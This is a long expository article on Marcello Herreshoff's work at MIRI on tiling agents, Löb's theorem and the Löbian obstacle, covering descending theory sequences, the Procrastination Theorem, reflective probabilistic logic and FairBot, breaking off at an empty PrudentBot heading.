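# Marcello Herreshoff's early work on tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

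## Herreshoff's work with MIRI and the logic behind it

Marcello Herreshoff, a mathematician and software engineer, was working on AI theory with Eliezer Yudkowsky by 2007. Herreshoff later became a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. In 2013 Herreshoff and Yudkowsky wrote a draft paper on "tiling agents", AI systems whose decision rules approve of building successors with much the same design and the same goals. Most of the paper is about why this is hard to arrange. An agent that acts only on what it can prove seems unable to trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does, because of a theorem about mathematical proof that the logician Martin Hugo Löb published in 1955. Herreshoff also co-authored a paper on systems that assign probabilities to statements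 about their own beliefs, and one on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code.

MIRI outlined his career when it announced his hiring in 2017. He earned a mathematics degree with honors at Stanford and two honorable mentions in the Putnam Competition, a contest for university students. He then spent five years as a software engineer at Google, where he gained experience in machine learning. The announcement does not mention his job at Quixey, a start-up that built a search engine for apps. On *All of Marcello's Comments + Replies*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, Marcello writes that he left Quixey to have more time for his own thoughts and projects. The account is almost certainly Herreshoff's. Its post *LessWrong anti-kibitzer* offers a script for hiding authors' names and scores, and the comments link to a newer version under the GitHub name "mherreshoff". MIRI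 dates his time at Google from late 2012 to late 2016, so he presumably worked at Quixey before then.

### From apprentice to research fellow

Yudkowsky describes their first meeting in *Say Not “Complexity”*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Herreshoff had competed at the national level in mathematical and computing olympiads. To find out whether he could learn to think about AI, Yudkowsky asked him how an AI might work out for itself the laws of a Rubik's Cube, including the idea of a reusable sequence of moves. Herreshoff answered that the AI would need "complexity". Yudkowsky objected that the word predicted nothing. Herreshoff saw the point, compared the word to "emergence", and went back to thinking about how the thing might happen. He then worked with Yudkowsky for a year as what Yudkowsky calls an apprentice. When they reached a step they did not understand, they wrote that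 X "magically" does Y, to keep the gap visible.

MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Say Not "Complexity"*, gives 29 August 2007 as the essay's original date. If the year of joint work was over by then, it had begun by the summer of 2006. The first record of their work on Löb's theorem is from a year later, in Yudkowsky's post *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem*, published on 17 August 2008 according to *[SEQ RERUN] The Cartoon Guide to Lob’s Theorem*. Yudkowsky writes that he and Herreshoff drew the proof as a cartoon to see its truth at a glance. He adds that an inability to trust a proof system just like one's own "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs". The 2013 draft addresses the same problem five years later. Yudkowsky wrote the 2008 sentence, but it is unclear which of the two thought of the problem.

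The institute held its first research workshop from 11 to 18 November 2012, while it was still the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. (It became MIRI on 30 January 2013, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki.) The four participants were Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Mihály Bárász of Google, and Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley. MIRI (2013) reported the following March that they had found a form of probabilistic logic that escapes many classical paradoxes of self-reference. The report added that a similar approach might get around Löb's theorem, but that nobody had explored this yet. MIRI's later list, *Research Workshops*, describes the same week as a "line of attack on the Löbian obstacle", which makes the aim sound more settled than it does in the 2013 report.

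Herreshoff also attended the second workshop, from 3 to 24 April 2013. MIRI had planned it in two parts, with twelve people for the first nine days and then only the original four. According to MIRI, the workshop produced the paper on cooperating programs, an improved version of the November result, and progress on mathematician Benya Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle. On 13 April, just after the second part began, MIRI announced that it would cut back on public outreach and turn to mathematical research.

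He came back in July 2013, when eight participants worked on the Löbian obstacle and on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Their main result was negative. They proved that a probability distribution that learns from examples, and so becomes certain of every true Π1 statement, can still give probability zero to true Π2 statements. A Π1 statement has the form "every number passes some mechanical check", and a Π2 statement has the form "for every number there is another that stands in some checkable relation to it".

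MIRI does not list Herreshoff at the three remaining workshops of 2013, although the December workshop took up the Löbian obstacle again. He returned in May 2014 for a meeting of past participants, and then in October, November and December 2016. The October and December meetings dealt with safety problems in machine learning, such as how a system learns a concept conservatively, and the November meeting dealt with MIRI's more theoretical agenda.

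He and Sam Eisenstat, who also came from Google, began their fellowships in the first half of April 2017. MIRI gave his interests as logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts not yet worked out) and the design of reflective agents. Little is recorded about him after this. He is not among the participants at MIRI's workshops of November 2017 and July 2018, and it is unclear how long he stayed. The sparse record is weak evidence about how much he did, because MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its research private by default.

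One undated comment shows him working on self-reference. It grew out of discussions with "Sam, Scott, and Jack", probably Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Jack Gallagher, who all attended MIRI workshops. The problem is to find a space X whose points represent all the continuous functions from X to a given space A, with nearby points representing nearby functions. Marcello's argument reduces this problem to another one without solving it. He shows that it would be enough to find an X whose points represent all the continuous functions from X to itself, provided that A sits inside X and some continuous map sends X onto A while leaving every point of A fixed. Any continuous function from X to A is also a function from X to X, so some point represents it, and applying the map to its outputs gives back the original function.

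Herreshoff has written little under his own name about the dangers of AI. His most relevant comment is a reply to a Twitter thread in which the researcher Owain Evans compared a language model's output to an average of many faces. Herreshoff thinks the analogy fails because nearly every face in the data has a nose, so the averaged nose is based on plenty of evidence, whereas the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length and a model has to extrapolate to most of them. What models happened to learn will therefore matter once users start "poking them in unanticipated ways". He also doubts that there will be an easy way to explain how the learned computations make up a model's personality, and says he would be relieved to be wrong. These comments don't address tiling or Löb's theorem, so his position on those has to be taken from papers he wrote with others, not from Yudkowsky's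 many statements on AI risk.

### Peano arithmetic and the provability box

Those papers assume some background in logic. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms specify how addition, multiplication and "the next number" behave. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA is a first-order theory, which means that its "for all" and "there exists" range over numbers, not sets of numbers.

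PA has no words for proofs, but Kurt Gödel found a way to express facts about them by assigning a code number to every formula and every finite list of formulas. Checking whether a list is a valid PA proof is mechanical, so it can be done as a calculation on code numbers. "Some number codes a proof of φ" can therefore be written as a sentence of arithmetic, though a very long one. Logicians abbreviate this sentence as □φ. The symbol □, called the provability box, refers to provability in a particular theory, here PA.

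If PA proves φ, then □φ is true, and PA also proves □φ, because the proof of φ can be written as a code number and checked by calculation. If φ has no proof, then □φ is false, but PA cannot prove that □φ is false for any φ unless PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof that even one sentence is unprovable would amount to a proof that PA is consistent. Gödel showed that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

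The soundness schema is the collection of all sentences of the form □φ → φ, which means "if PA proves φ, then φ". A collection is needed because PA cannot define truth for its own sentences, so no single sentence of PA can mean "everything provable is true". Mathematicians accept every instance. In *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, which thanks Herreshoff and the logician Torkel Franzén, Yudkowsky (2020) attributes this trust to ordinary induction from experience, since PA has always turned out to be right. He then suggests that we could trust PA even more if it asserted its own soundness. That seems too generous, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including those that assert its own soundness, so the assertion would be poor evidence even if we could get it.

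Soundness is also a much stronger condition than consistency. PA is consistent if it does not prove 0 = 1, which is expressed in arithmetic as ¬□(0 = 1), or Con(PA). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* covers in the same chapter as Löb's theorem, states that no sufficiently strong consistent theory proves its own consistency. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), adding the negation, □(0 = 1), as a new axiom does not produce a contradiction.

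The resulting theory is consistent, but it proves a false statement, that some number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1. No such number exists in the standard model, which consists of the ordinary natural numbers. The theory holds only in nonstandard models, which obey all of PA's axioms but contain extra elements, each larger than every ordinary number. One of these extra elements satisfies the formula for "encodes a proof of 0 = 1", but it doesn't correspond to any finite list of formulas. An agent that reasoned in this theory would never contradict itself, but it would be mistaken about what PA can prove.

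### Löb's theorem

PA cannot prove the whole soundness schema, because the instance for 0 = 1 is just Con(PA) in another form. Löb's theorem also rules out proving a useful part of the schema, because PA can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ. For example, a PA proof of "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5" would yield a PA proof that 1 + 2 = 5. Similarly, a PA proof of "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" would yield a PA proof of the conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

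The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Yudkowsky compares it to "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If that sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists. This is exactly what the sentence claims, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. L involves no paradox because it is about provability in PA, which arithmetic can express. L refers to itself indirectly, through a recipe for substituting one formula into another, and the result is L. PA therefore proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ.

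Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. The following reasoning all goes through inside PA.

1. Assume □L, that is, that L has a proof. Because L is equivalent to □L → φ, that sentence has a proof too.
2. If L has a proof, one can check it, so "L is provable" also has a proof.
3. Put the two proofs together, and the result is a proof of φ. So PA proves □L → □φ.
4. By supposition PA proves □φ → φ. So PA proves □L → φ.
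5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L. So PA proves L, and since it proves L it also proves □L.
6. From □L and □L → φ, PA proves φ.

Löb's theorem can be written as □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Yudkowsky's post sets a puzzle using a version without the outer boxes, (□φ → φ) → φ, which leads straight to a proof that 2 = 1. If PA is consistent, this version fails when φ is 2 = 1, because □(2 = 1) → 2 = 1 is true (its first half is false) but 2 = 1 is false. One of the commenters traced the error to the fifth step, which passes from L to □L. That step is legitimate when L is a theorem of PA. If □φ → φ is only an assumption, then L follows from PA together with that assumption, which does not make L provable in PA alone.

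A mathematician can add the soundness schema for PA to PA as new axioms. The new theory is stronger than PA, and it is sound if PA is. But it has its own provability predicate, to which Löb's theorem also applies. However many times the mathematician repeats this step, each theory in the resulting tower proves the soundness of the theories below it but not its own.

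## Trusting a successor by proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced an early draft, the two did the research, then refined it with Bárász and Christiano at the November 2012 workshop and again at the April 2013 workshop.

The paper treats self-modification as a special case of building another agent. An AI that rewrites its own code is in effect building a successor, mostly from its own parts, and handing control to it. Most such rewrites should leave most of the design unchanged, so the design repeats from one successor to the next like tiles on a floor.

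### Acting only on proof

Each agent in the paper has a goal G, a set of possible actions, and a theory T, such as PA, in which it can describe its surroundings. It takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action achieves G. If it finds no such proof, it does nothing, which is harmless.

In the paper's example, the agent can write numbers into two registers. It earns $20 if the numbers sum to 8 and multiply to 12, gets $0 if it leaves the registers untouched, and loses $1,000 in every other case. It can easily prove that 2 and 6 will work. The penalty makes it sensible to insist on proof, because an agent that guessed would have to be right about 98% of the time to break even.

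Now suppose that the agent builds a successor and leaves the registers to it. Building the successor is an action like any other, so the parent needs a proof that it will lead to G or to the harmless default. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove this much:

- For every action b, if the successor takes b, then the successor's theory proves "b achieves G".

But what it needs is this:

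- For every action b, if the successor takes b, then b achieves G.

The parent has to go from "the successor proved it" to "it is true". If φ is the sentence "b achieves G", the missing step is □φ → φ, where the box stands for provability in the successor's theory. The parent can't name the action b in advance, so it needs this implication for every action the successor might take. This amounts to the soundness schema for the successor's theory, or at least the part of it that deals with actions and goals.

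In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe an agent with two parts. One part, which may be clever but isn't fully trusted, suggests an action along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as that of a default action. The other part checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof is invalid. A human designer can see that such an agent never does worse than the default, provided that everything its theory proves is true. People assume this without noticing, but the agent can't prove it, so it can't use the same argument to justify a successor of the same design.

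### Why the successor has to be weaker

If parent and successor both use T, then T has to prove □φ → φ, where □ means provability in T. By Löb's theorem, T then already proves φ. If T proves every instance of this schema, it proves "b achieves G" for every action b, including writing 5 and 5 into the registers, so the rule about proofs would no longer protect the agent from bad actions.

Loosening the rule doesn't help. Suppose an action counts as acceptable if it is safe, or if T proves that it is acceptable. This definition makes it trivial to prove "if T proves that b is acceptable, then b is acceptable". Löb's theorem applies again, and T proves that every action is acceptable, even though it may seem that any chain of such proofs would have to end in a proof of safety.

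The parent can instead trust a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares use a tower of theories like the one built on PA earlier, but start it from ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can do nearly all their work. An agent that starts seven levels up can justify a successor six levels up by the argument above. After seven rewrites, the agent uses ZFC itself and can't justify another rewrite.

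Logicians can continue the tower past all the finite levels by numbering the levels with ordinals, which extend counting into the infinite. Starting at a higher level still only postpones the end, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. An agent at the first infinite level, for example, has to give its successor some particular finite level, and the levels count down from there as before.

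The successors also lose mathematical ability with each level down. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. For a hydra of any given height, PA can prove that the player eventually wins, however badly they play. PA can't prove this for all heights at once. PA plus the soundness schema for PA can, because it can prove that PA has a proof for each height and that those proofs are correct. A successor one level below its parent loses theorems of this sort.

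### The three principles behind the obstacle

The paper explains the obstacle as a conflict between three principles, each of which seems reasonable for a self-modifying agent.

The Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that a parent should be able to approve a successor without working out exactly what it will do. If the parent could predict every action, the successor would hardly be smarter than the parent. The parent is therefore limited to general statements such as "whatever it does, it will have proved that the action achieves G".

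According to the tiling principle, an agent should be able to approve successors whose design is much like its own, including the theory in which they look for proofs.

The naturalistic principle requires an agent to treat itself and its successors as ordinary parts of the world, and to judge the act of building a successor by its consequences, as it would any other action. Fallenstein and Soares contrast this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which assumes that its future versions will maximize expected utility.

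Giving up any one of these removes the difficulty. If the parent could foresee that its successor would write 2 and 6, it could check the sum and product itself without trusting anyone's proofs. A parent that didn't care about tiling could settle for a weaker successor. And a parent that broke the naturalistic principle could have a special rule for approving exact copies of itself. But that rule wouldn't let it judge a successor with one small improvement, which is the case that matters most for self-improvement.

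All of this concerns agents that act on proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility instead.

### Herreshoff's descending sequence

The countdown ends because every level rests on a lowest one. One way to avoid this is a list of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … that has no lowest one, in which each theory "trusts" the next, meaning that it proves the next theory's soundness schema. An agent using T₀ could then build a successor that uses T₁, and the line of successors would never run out.

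The obvious way to get such a list is to define each Tₙ as PA plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. The definition is circular, but the technique behind Löb's sentence L makes it legitimate. However, all of the resulting theories are inconsistent. To see why, suppose PA proved "every theory on the list is inconsistent". Each theory contains PA, so each would prove that the next one is inconsistent. Each also proves that the next one is consistent, because it includes the soundness schema for the next one. So each theory would be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that they are all inconsistent, then they are all inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they are all inconsistent, and this is true because PA is sound.

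The paper credits Herreshoff with the repair, which is to put a condition on the trust. Each Tₙ now consists of PA and every sentence of this form:

- If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then □φ → φ, where the box stands for provability in Tₙ₊₁.

ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and is far stronger than PA. If ZF is consistent, then for any particular n, PA can prove by calculation that n doesn't encode such a proof. So T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on without end. But PA can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would be a proof that ZF is consistent. The argument against the simpler list required PA to prove that every theory on the list trusts the next, which PA can't do for this list.

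That blocks one route to a contradiction. To show that no other exists, the paper uses a theory slightly stronger than PA that can also express which sentences of arithmetic are true. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that T₀ proves a contradiction, and look for the first false line in the proof. It can't be an axiom of PA, so it must be one of the new axioms.
2. A new axiom of T₀ is false only if 0 meets the condition and T₁ proves some false sentence φ.
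3. Now look for the first false line in T₁'s proof of φ. By the same reasoning, 1 meets the condition and T₂ proves something false.
4. This continues forever, so every number meets the condition. In other words, ZF is consistent.

The stronger theory therefore proves "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, the stronger theory could prove that too, using the derivation of the contradiction, and so prove that ZF is consistent. ZF can prove everything about numbers that the stronger theory can, so ZF would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, ZF can do this only if it is inconsistent. So T₀ is consistent if ZF is.

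After the repair, all of Herreshoff's theories prove that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF, although as far as anybody knows there is no such number. To see why, suppose we add to every theory on the list the assumption that all numbers meet the condition. The condition then does nothing, and we are back with the simpler list and its contradictions. So each Tₙ, without the extra assumption, proves that the assumption is false. An agent could use these theories to build successors forever without contradicting itself, but it would wrongly believe that ZF is inconsistent.

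### The Procrastination Theorem

A better condition would not have avoided this. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved the Procrastination Theorem, which states that if every theory in an infinite sequence extends PA and proves the soundness schema of the next, then every theory in the sequence proves something false about the natural numbers and can hold only in nonstandard models.

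The name comes from an example that Fallenstein and Soares also use. An agent wants somebody to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that waiting is still fine. Either way the button will get pressed, so it can safely wait. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

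We can turn this into a proof of the theorem by considering a line of agents numbered from 0. Agent n presses the button unless Tₙ₊₁ proves that some later agent will press it.

1. Within Tₙ we can argue that either agent n presses the button, or Tₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent will. In the second case a later agent really will press it, because Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁. So Tₙ proves that agent n or a later one presses the button.
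2. The same goes for Tₙ₊₁, which proves that some agent after n presses the button. So agent n leaves it alone.
3. This holds for every n. No agent ever presses the button, although T₀ proves that one of them will.

T₀ can still be consistent, because in its nonstandard models an agent with a nonstandard number does press the button.

Yudkowsky wrote a separate note on the paradox, one of the reports announced in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). A reader pointed out that the proof relies on an assumption missing from the note, namely that arithmetic can define which theory is at each place on the list. Without this assumption, "agent n presses the button" isn't a sentence of arithmetic. Fallenstein agreed. The omission matters little for AI, because an agent has to be able to compute which theory its successor will use, and arithmetic can define anything computable.

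The paradox also shows a benefit of the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares note that an agent using plain ZFC presses the button because it can't prove that its next version will. Any way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing back the endless delay. The theorem rules out doing this with true theories that trust each other completely, so the remaining option is to weaken the trust.

### Trust for an unknown number of steps

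Fallenstein independently found a solution that uses one theory for all the agents. It adds to PA a symbol κ, which stands for some natural number, and says almost nothing about which one. The new axioms all have this form:

- If κ > 0, then □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1).

The box refers to the new theory itself, so if the theory proves something about κ, and κ isn't zero, the same thing is true of κ − 1. κ drops by one each time an agent trusts a successor.

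The proof that this theory is consistent is much shorter than the one for Herreshoff's list. If κ is 0, the axioms are trivially true because "κ > 0" is false. Suppose the axioms are all true when κ is some number n. Then everything the theory proves is true when κ is n, which is what the axioms require when κ is n + 1. By induction, the axioms are true in the standard model of arithmetic for every value of κ, so the theory proves nothing false about arithmetic.

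Suppose that each agent must prove that its goal will hold for the next κ steps. The successor starts one step later, so its proof extends one step further into the future than the parent needs. The parent can only trust the proof with κ − 1 in place of κ, but this just removes the extra step, so the parent still gets the guarantee it needs. Viewed from outside, the guarantee holds for any number of steps, since κ could be any number.

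The theory can't prove that κ is greater than 0, so it never proves its own soundness unconditionally, and the Procrastination Theorem doesn't apply. The approach's weakness is that nobody has explained what κ represents. It counts how many more times the agent may trust a successor, but no fact about the world determines its value, and it's hard to see why a rational agent would come to believe in such a number.

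### True theories that prove only consistency

Another way to weaken the trust is to ask each theory to prove only that the next one is consistent. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a sequence of such theories that Fallenstein and Christiano worked out, building on work by Herreshoff and others. The sequence keeps Herreshoff's condition, with ZFC in place of ZF. Each Tₙ is PA plus the axiom that if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* dates the workshop to 14–20 December 2013.

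A variation on the earlier proof shows that the theories are consistent if ZFC is. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the first number that encodes a contradiction in it. The axiom of Tₙ then adds nothing to PA, so Tₙ is just PA. The theory before it is PA plus "PA is consistent", the one before that adds the consistency of this theory in turn, and so on back to T₀. ZFC can prove that all of these are consistent. It therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", and from there the argument ends as it did for Herreshoff's list. This time the theories are also true, because the only new axiom of Tₙ ends with the correct claim that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

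Consistency is enough for Π1 goals, which have the form "this never happens", such as Fallenstein's example "do not destroy the world". Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that the world is never destroyed, but it is destroyed at step 1,000. If the world is computable, PA can verify the destruction by computing the first 1,000 steps. Tₙ₊₁ contains PA, so it would prove both that the world is destroyed and that it never is. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it can rule this out and conclude that the world is never destroyed.

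The argument doesn't apply to the claim that the button gets pressed at some point. If Tₙ₊₁ wrongly proves that an agent will press the button, no finite amount of checking will expose the mistake, because the agent might always press it later. A consistent theory can prove a false claim of this kind, just as PA with □(0 = 1) added falsely proves that PA is inconsistent.

The restriction is milder than it sounds. Fallenstein and Soares consider agents that add up their rewards over time and give less weight to later ones. They show that, if the rewards and weights are computable, "this action yields at least as much in total as the default" can also be expressed as a statement that something never happens. Such an agent has a reason to press the button soon, because a later reward counts for less.

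Each successor on this list still proves slightly less than its parent, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ itself doesn't prove. But a theory's strength is usually measured by its proof-theoretic ordinal, and ordinals can't decrease forever, so from some point on every theory in the list has the same ordinal.

The two solutions in the 2013 paper therefore meet two of the demands on a tiling agent. The line of successors can go on forever, and no successor's mathematics falls below PA. They don't meet two others. The agent should be able to trust its successor's proofs without reservation while believing only true things, but the Procrastination Theorem rules this out for any list of this kind. The agent should also have some reason to believe the theory it uses, and neither a contradiction in ZF nor an unexplained κ provides one.

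## Two further papers on self-reference

The solutions in the tiling paper still base trust on proof but limit how far that trust goes. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Herreshoff, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Bárász instead allow a reasoner's knowledge of its own beliefs to be inexact. Herreshoff's other joint paper from this period uses Löb's theorem as a tool to make programs cooperate.

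### A loophole in Tarski's theorem

Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a language able to express arithmetic can't contain its own truth predicate, a formula that holds of a sentence's code number exactly when the sentence is true. With such a formula one could write a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it wasn't. Tarski concluded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, that one has to define truth for a language in a stronger language. Another response is to treat the troublesome sentences as neither true nor false. In an extract printed in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the four researchers object that this leaves many useful statements undefined along with the paradoxes.

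They replace truth with probability. A function P gives every sentence a number. P is coherent if it comes from some way of spreading probability over the models of a theory, so that P(φ) is the total probability of the models in which φ holds. They then add a symbol for P to the language, so that sentences can mention the system's own probabilities, and require the following reflection principle for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

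- If a < P(φ) < b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".

So if the system's probability for φ lies strictly between two bounds, the system is certain that it lies between them. The principle doesn't include the converse, that whatever the system is certain of about its own probabilities is true. Adding the converse would bring the contradiction back. Consider the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 1". If the system does give it a probability below 1, then by the principle it is certain of that, and so certain of the sentence. The probability must therefore be 1. But then the system is certain that the probability is below 1, and by the converse the probability is below 1, which is a contradiction.

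Without the converse, such sentences are harmless. Take "you assign me probability below 30%".

1. Suppose the system gives it less than 30%. Then it is certain of having done so, hence certain of the sentence, and the probability should have been 100%.
2. Suppose it gives more than 30%. Then it is certain that the sentence is false, and the probability should have been 0.
3. That leaves exactly 30%. The system is certain that its probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and equally certain of any narrower range around 30%, but it can't tell on which side of 30% the number falls. It gives a 30% chance to "slightly below", which is what the sentence asserts.

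The sentence is false when viewed from outside the system, since 30% is not below 30%. The system's error here is smaller than any positive number.

### Existence without an algorithm

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the proof that some P satisfies the reflection principle for all sentences at once. Each coherent P has a list of all true statements of the form "a < P(φ) < b". A coherent function is a partner of P if it assigns probability 1 to every statement on that list. Every P has at least one partner, and under certain conditions Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P is its own partner. That P assigns probability 1 to every statement on its own list, as the reflection principle requires.

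The bounds have to be strict because of one of the conditions, which is that if functions P₁, P₂, … approach P and their partners approach Q, then Q must be a partner of P. Strict bounds satisfy this condition. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) from some n onwards, so the partners from that point assign probability 1 to the statement that the value lies between a and b, and so does Q. The argument would fail for exact values, because Pₙ(φ) can approach 0.3 without ever equaling it.

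The proof gives no method for calculating P. It also leaves open how an agent would use P to approve a successor, which was the original purpose.

Christiano had brought the idea to MIRI's first workshop. The group spent the week proving that one version after another was impossible or wouldn't help with self-modifying AI. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that held up. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013), a notice of a talk Christiano gave at Harvard that October, credits him with the approach and the workshops with developing it. It is unclear which of the later steps were Herreshoff's.

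### What the system can't believe about itself

P obeys the reflection principle, but it can't be certain that it does. If it were certain of both the principle and its own coherence, the sentence "you are less than certain of me" would again lead to a contradiction. By the first half of the earlier argument, P gives this sentence probability 1, so it is certain that the sentence's probability is below 1. Since it is also certain of the principle, it can repeat that half of the argument for itself and become certain that the probability is exactly 1, but it can't be certain of both. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* extends this result by showing that P can't give even a small positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and obeys the principle. The paper's author had hoped that a system could start with a small probability and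 build up self-trust by repeatedly assuming that the claim was true.

This is awkward for tiling because a parent needs the general principle to trust a successor of its own design, and the system has only the individual cases. However, a system can satisfy a weaker principle about averages while being certain that it does. This principle requires the system's expectation of its own expectation to be right, so overestimates and underestimates may cancel.

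Other treatments of self-referential probability have similar limits. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) starts from a small set of axioms and shows that they become inconsistent if one adds the rule "if you are certain of φ, you are certain that you are certain of φ". *How to express self-referential probability* again uses gaps, with a method Saul Kripke devised for truth. For some sentences it fixes only a range of probabilities, which may be as wide as 0 to 1.

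Another obstacle is that no ordinary program can calculate a coherent P for a theory such as PA. P gives provable sentences probability 1 and refutable ones 0, so a program that calculated P accurately enough could separate the provable from the refutable, which no program can do. By December 2015 Sam Eisenstat and a collaborator had found a P that a machine could calculate if it could also determine whether any given program ever halts. This P, described in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, obeys the reflection principle for its own definition. To get this, they wrote the definition so that the underlying theory can prove almost nothing about how P behaves, which makes P less useful to an agent reasoning about itself.

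### Oracles, procrastination and logical induction

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) applies the same idea to programs. A program that can flip coins may ask an oracle whether some program outputs 1 with probability above p, and that program may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer correctly, except that it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. A program that asks whether it will output 1 with probability above a half, and then does the opposite, therefore outputs 1 with probability exactly a half. Such an oracle exists. Players who share one can reason about each other without an endless regress, which gives a foundation for the equilibria of ordinary game theory.

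Christiano's logic and reflective oracles both fail on the procrastination paradox. Suppose each agent in an endless line must press a button if it assigns a probability below 100% to a later agent pressing it, and may otherwise choose whether to press. The oracle's answers can consistently make every agent certain of a later press. Then no agent has to press, and none does. Each agent's certainty is consistent with the next agent's, but no actual press supports it. Fallenstein suggested restricting the agents to goals that very late actions barely affect. This is much like discounting rewards, which removes the paradox for agents that act on proofs.

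*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) continues the work on oracles. It shows that players who may not know what game they are in come to play strategies close to an equilibrium under suitable conditions. According to the paper, it is hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides an algorithm, which the 2013 paper does not. The algorithm assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and keeps revising them. The standard it meets is that, if its probabilities were market prices, no trader using a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An ordinary program can do this because the probabilities need to become coherent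 only in the limit, with no guarantee that they are coherent on any particular day. The algorithm learns to be accurate about its own current beliefs, and for sentences such as "your probability for me today is below 30%" its probabilities approach 30%.

### FairBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers a single round between two programs that can read each other's source code.

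J. V. Howard and other game theorists had already shown that such programs can cooperate. Their solution, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. But if someone adds a comment to one of two CliqueBots, both defect. A program could run the opponent's code to see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, neither ever finishes.

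FairBot instead cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Assuming PA proves only true things, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

FairBot's behavior against itself is less obvious, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. For two FairBots with different code, let A be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

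1. The first cooperates if PA proves B, and PA can establish this from the code. So PA proves □B → A, and likewise □A → B.
2. Put these together, and PA proves that if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains everything needed to prove each half. So PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. From steps 2 and 3, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". Each program finds its proof, and both cooperate.

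The tiling agent needed □φ → φ for every action, good or bad, whereas the programs here need it only for one sentence, which describes an outcome they both want. Their own rules make that implication true. If each program instead defected when it found a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperated, the same argument would show that both defect.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved that FairBot cooperates with itself, in an unpublished draft, and let the group reproduce the proof. The cooperation is robust in that the two FairBots don't need identical code. They can be written in different programming languages and even search for proofs in theories that contradict each other. For example, a FairBot that uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that uses PA plus "PA is consistent". But the first of these can be exploited. It would cooperate with a program that cooperates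 only if PA is inconsistent, and that program would defect.

### PrudentBot

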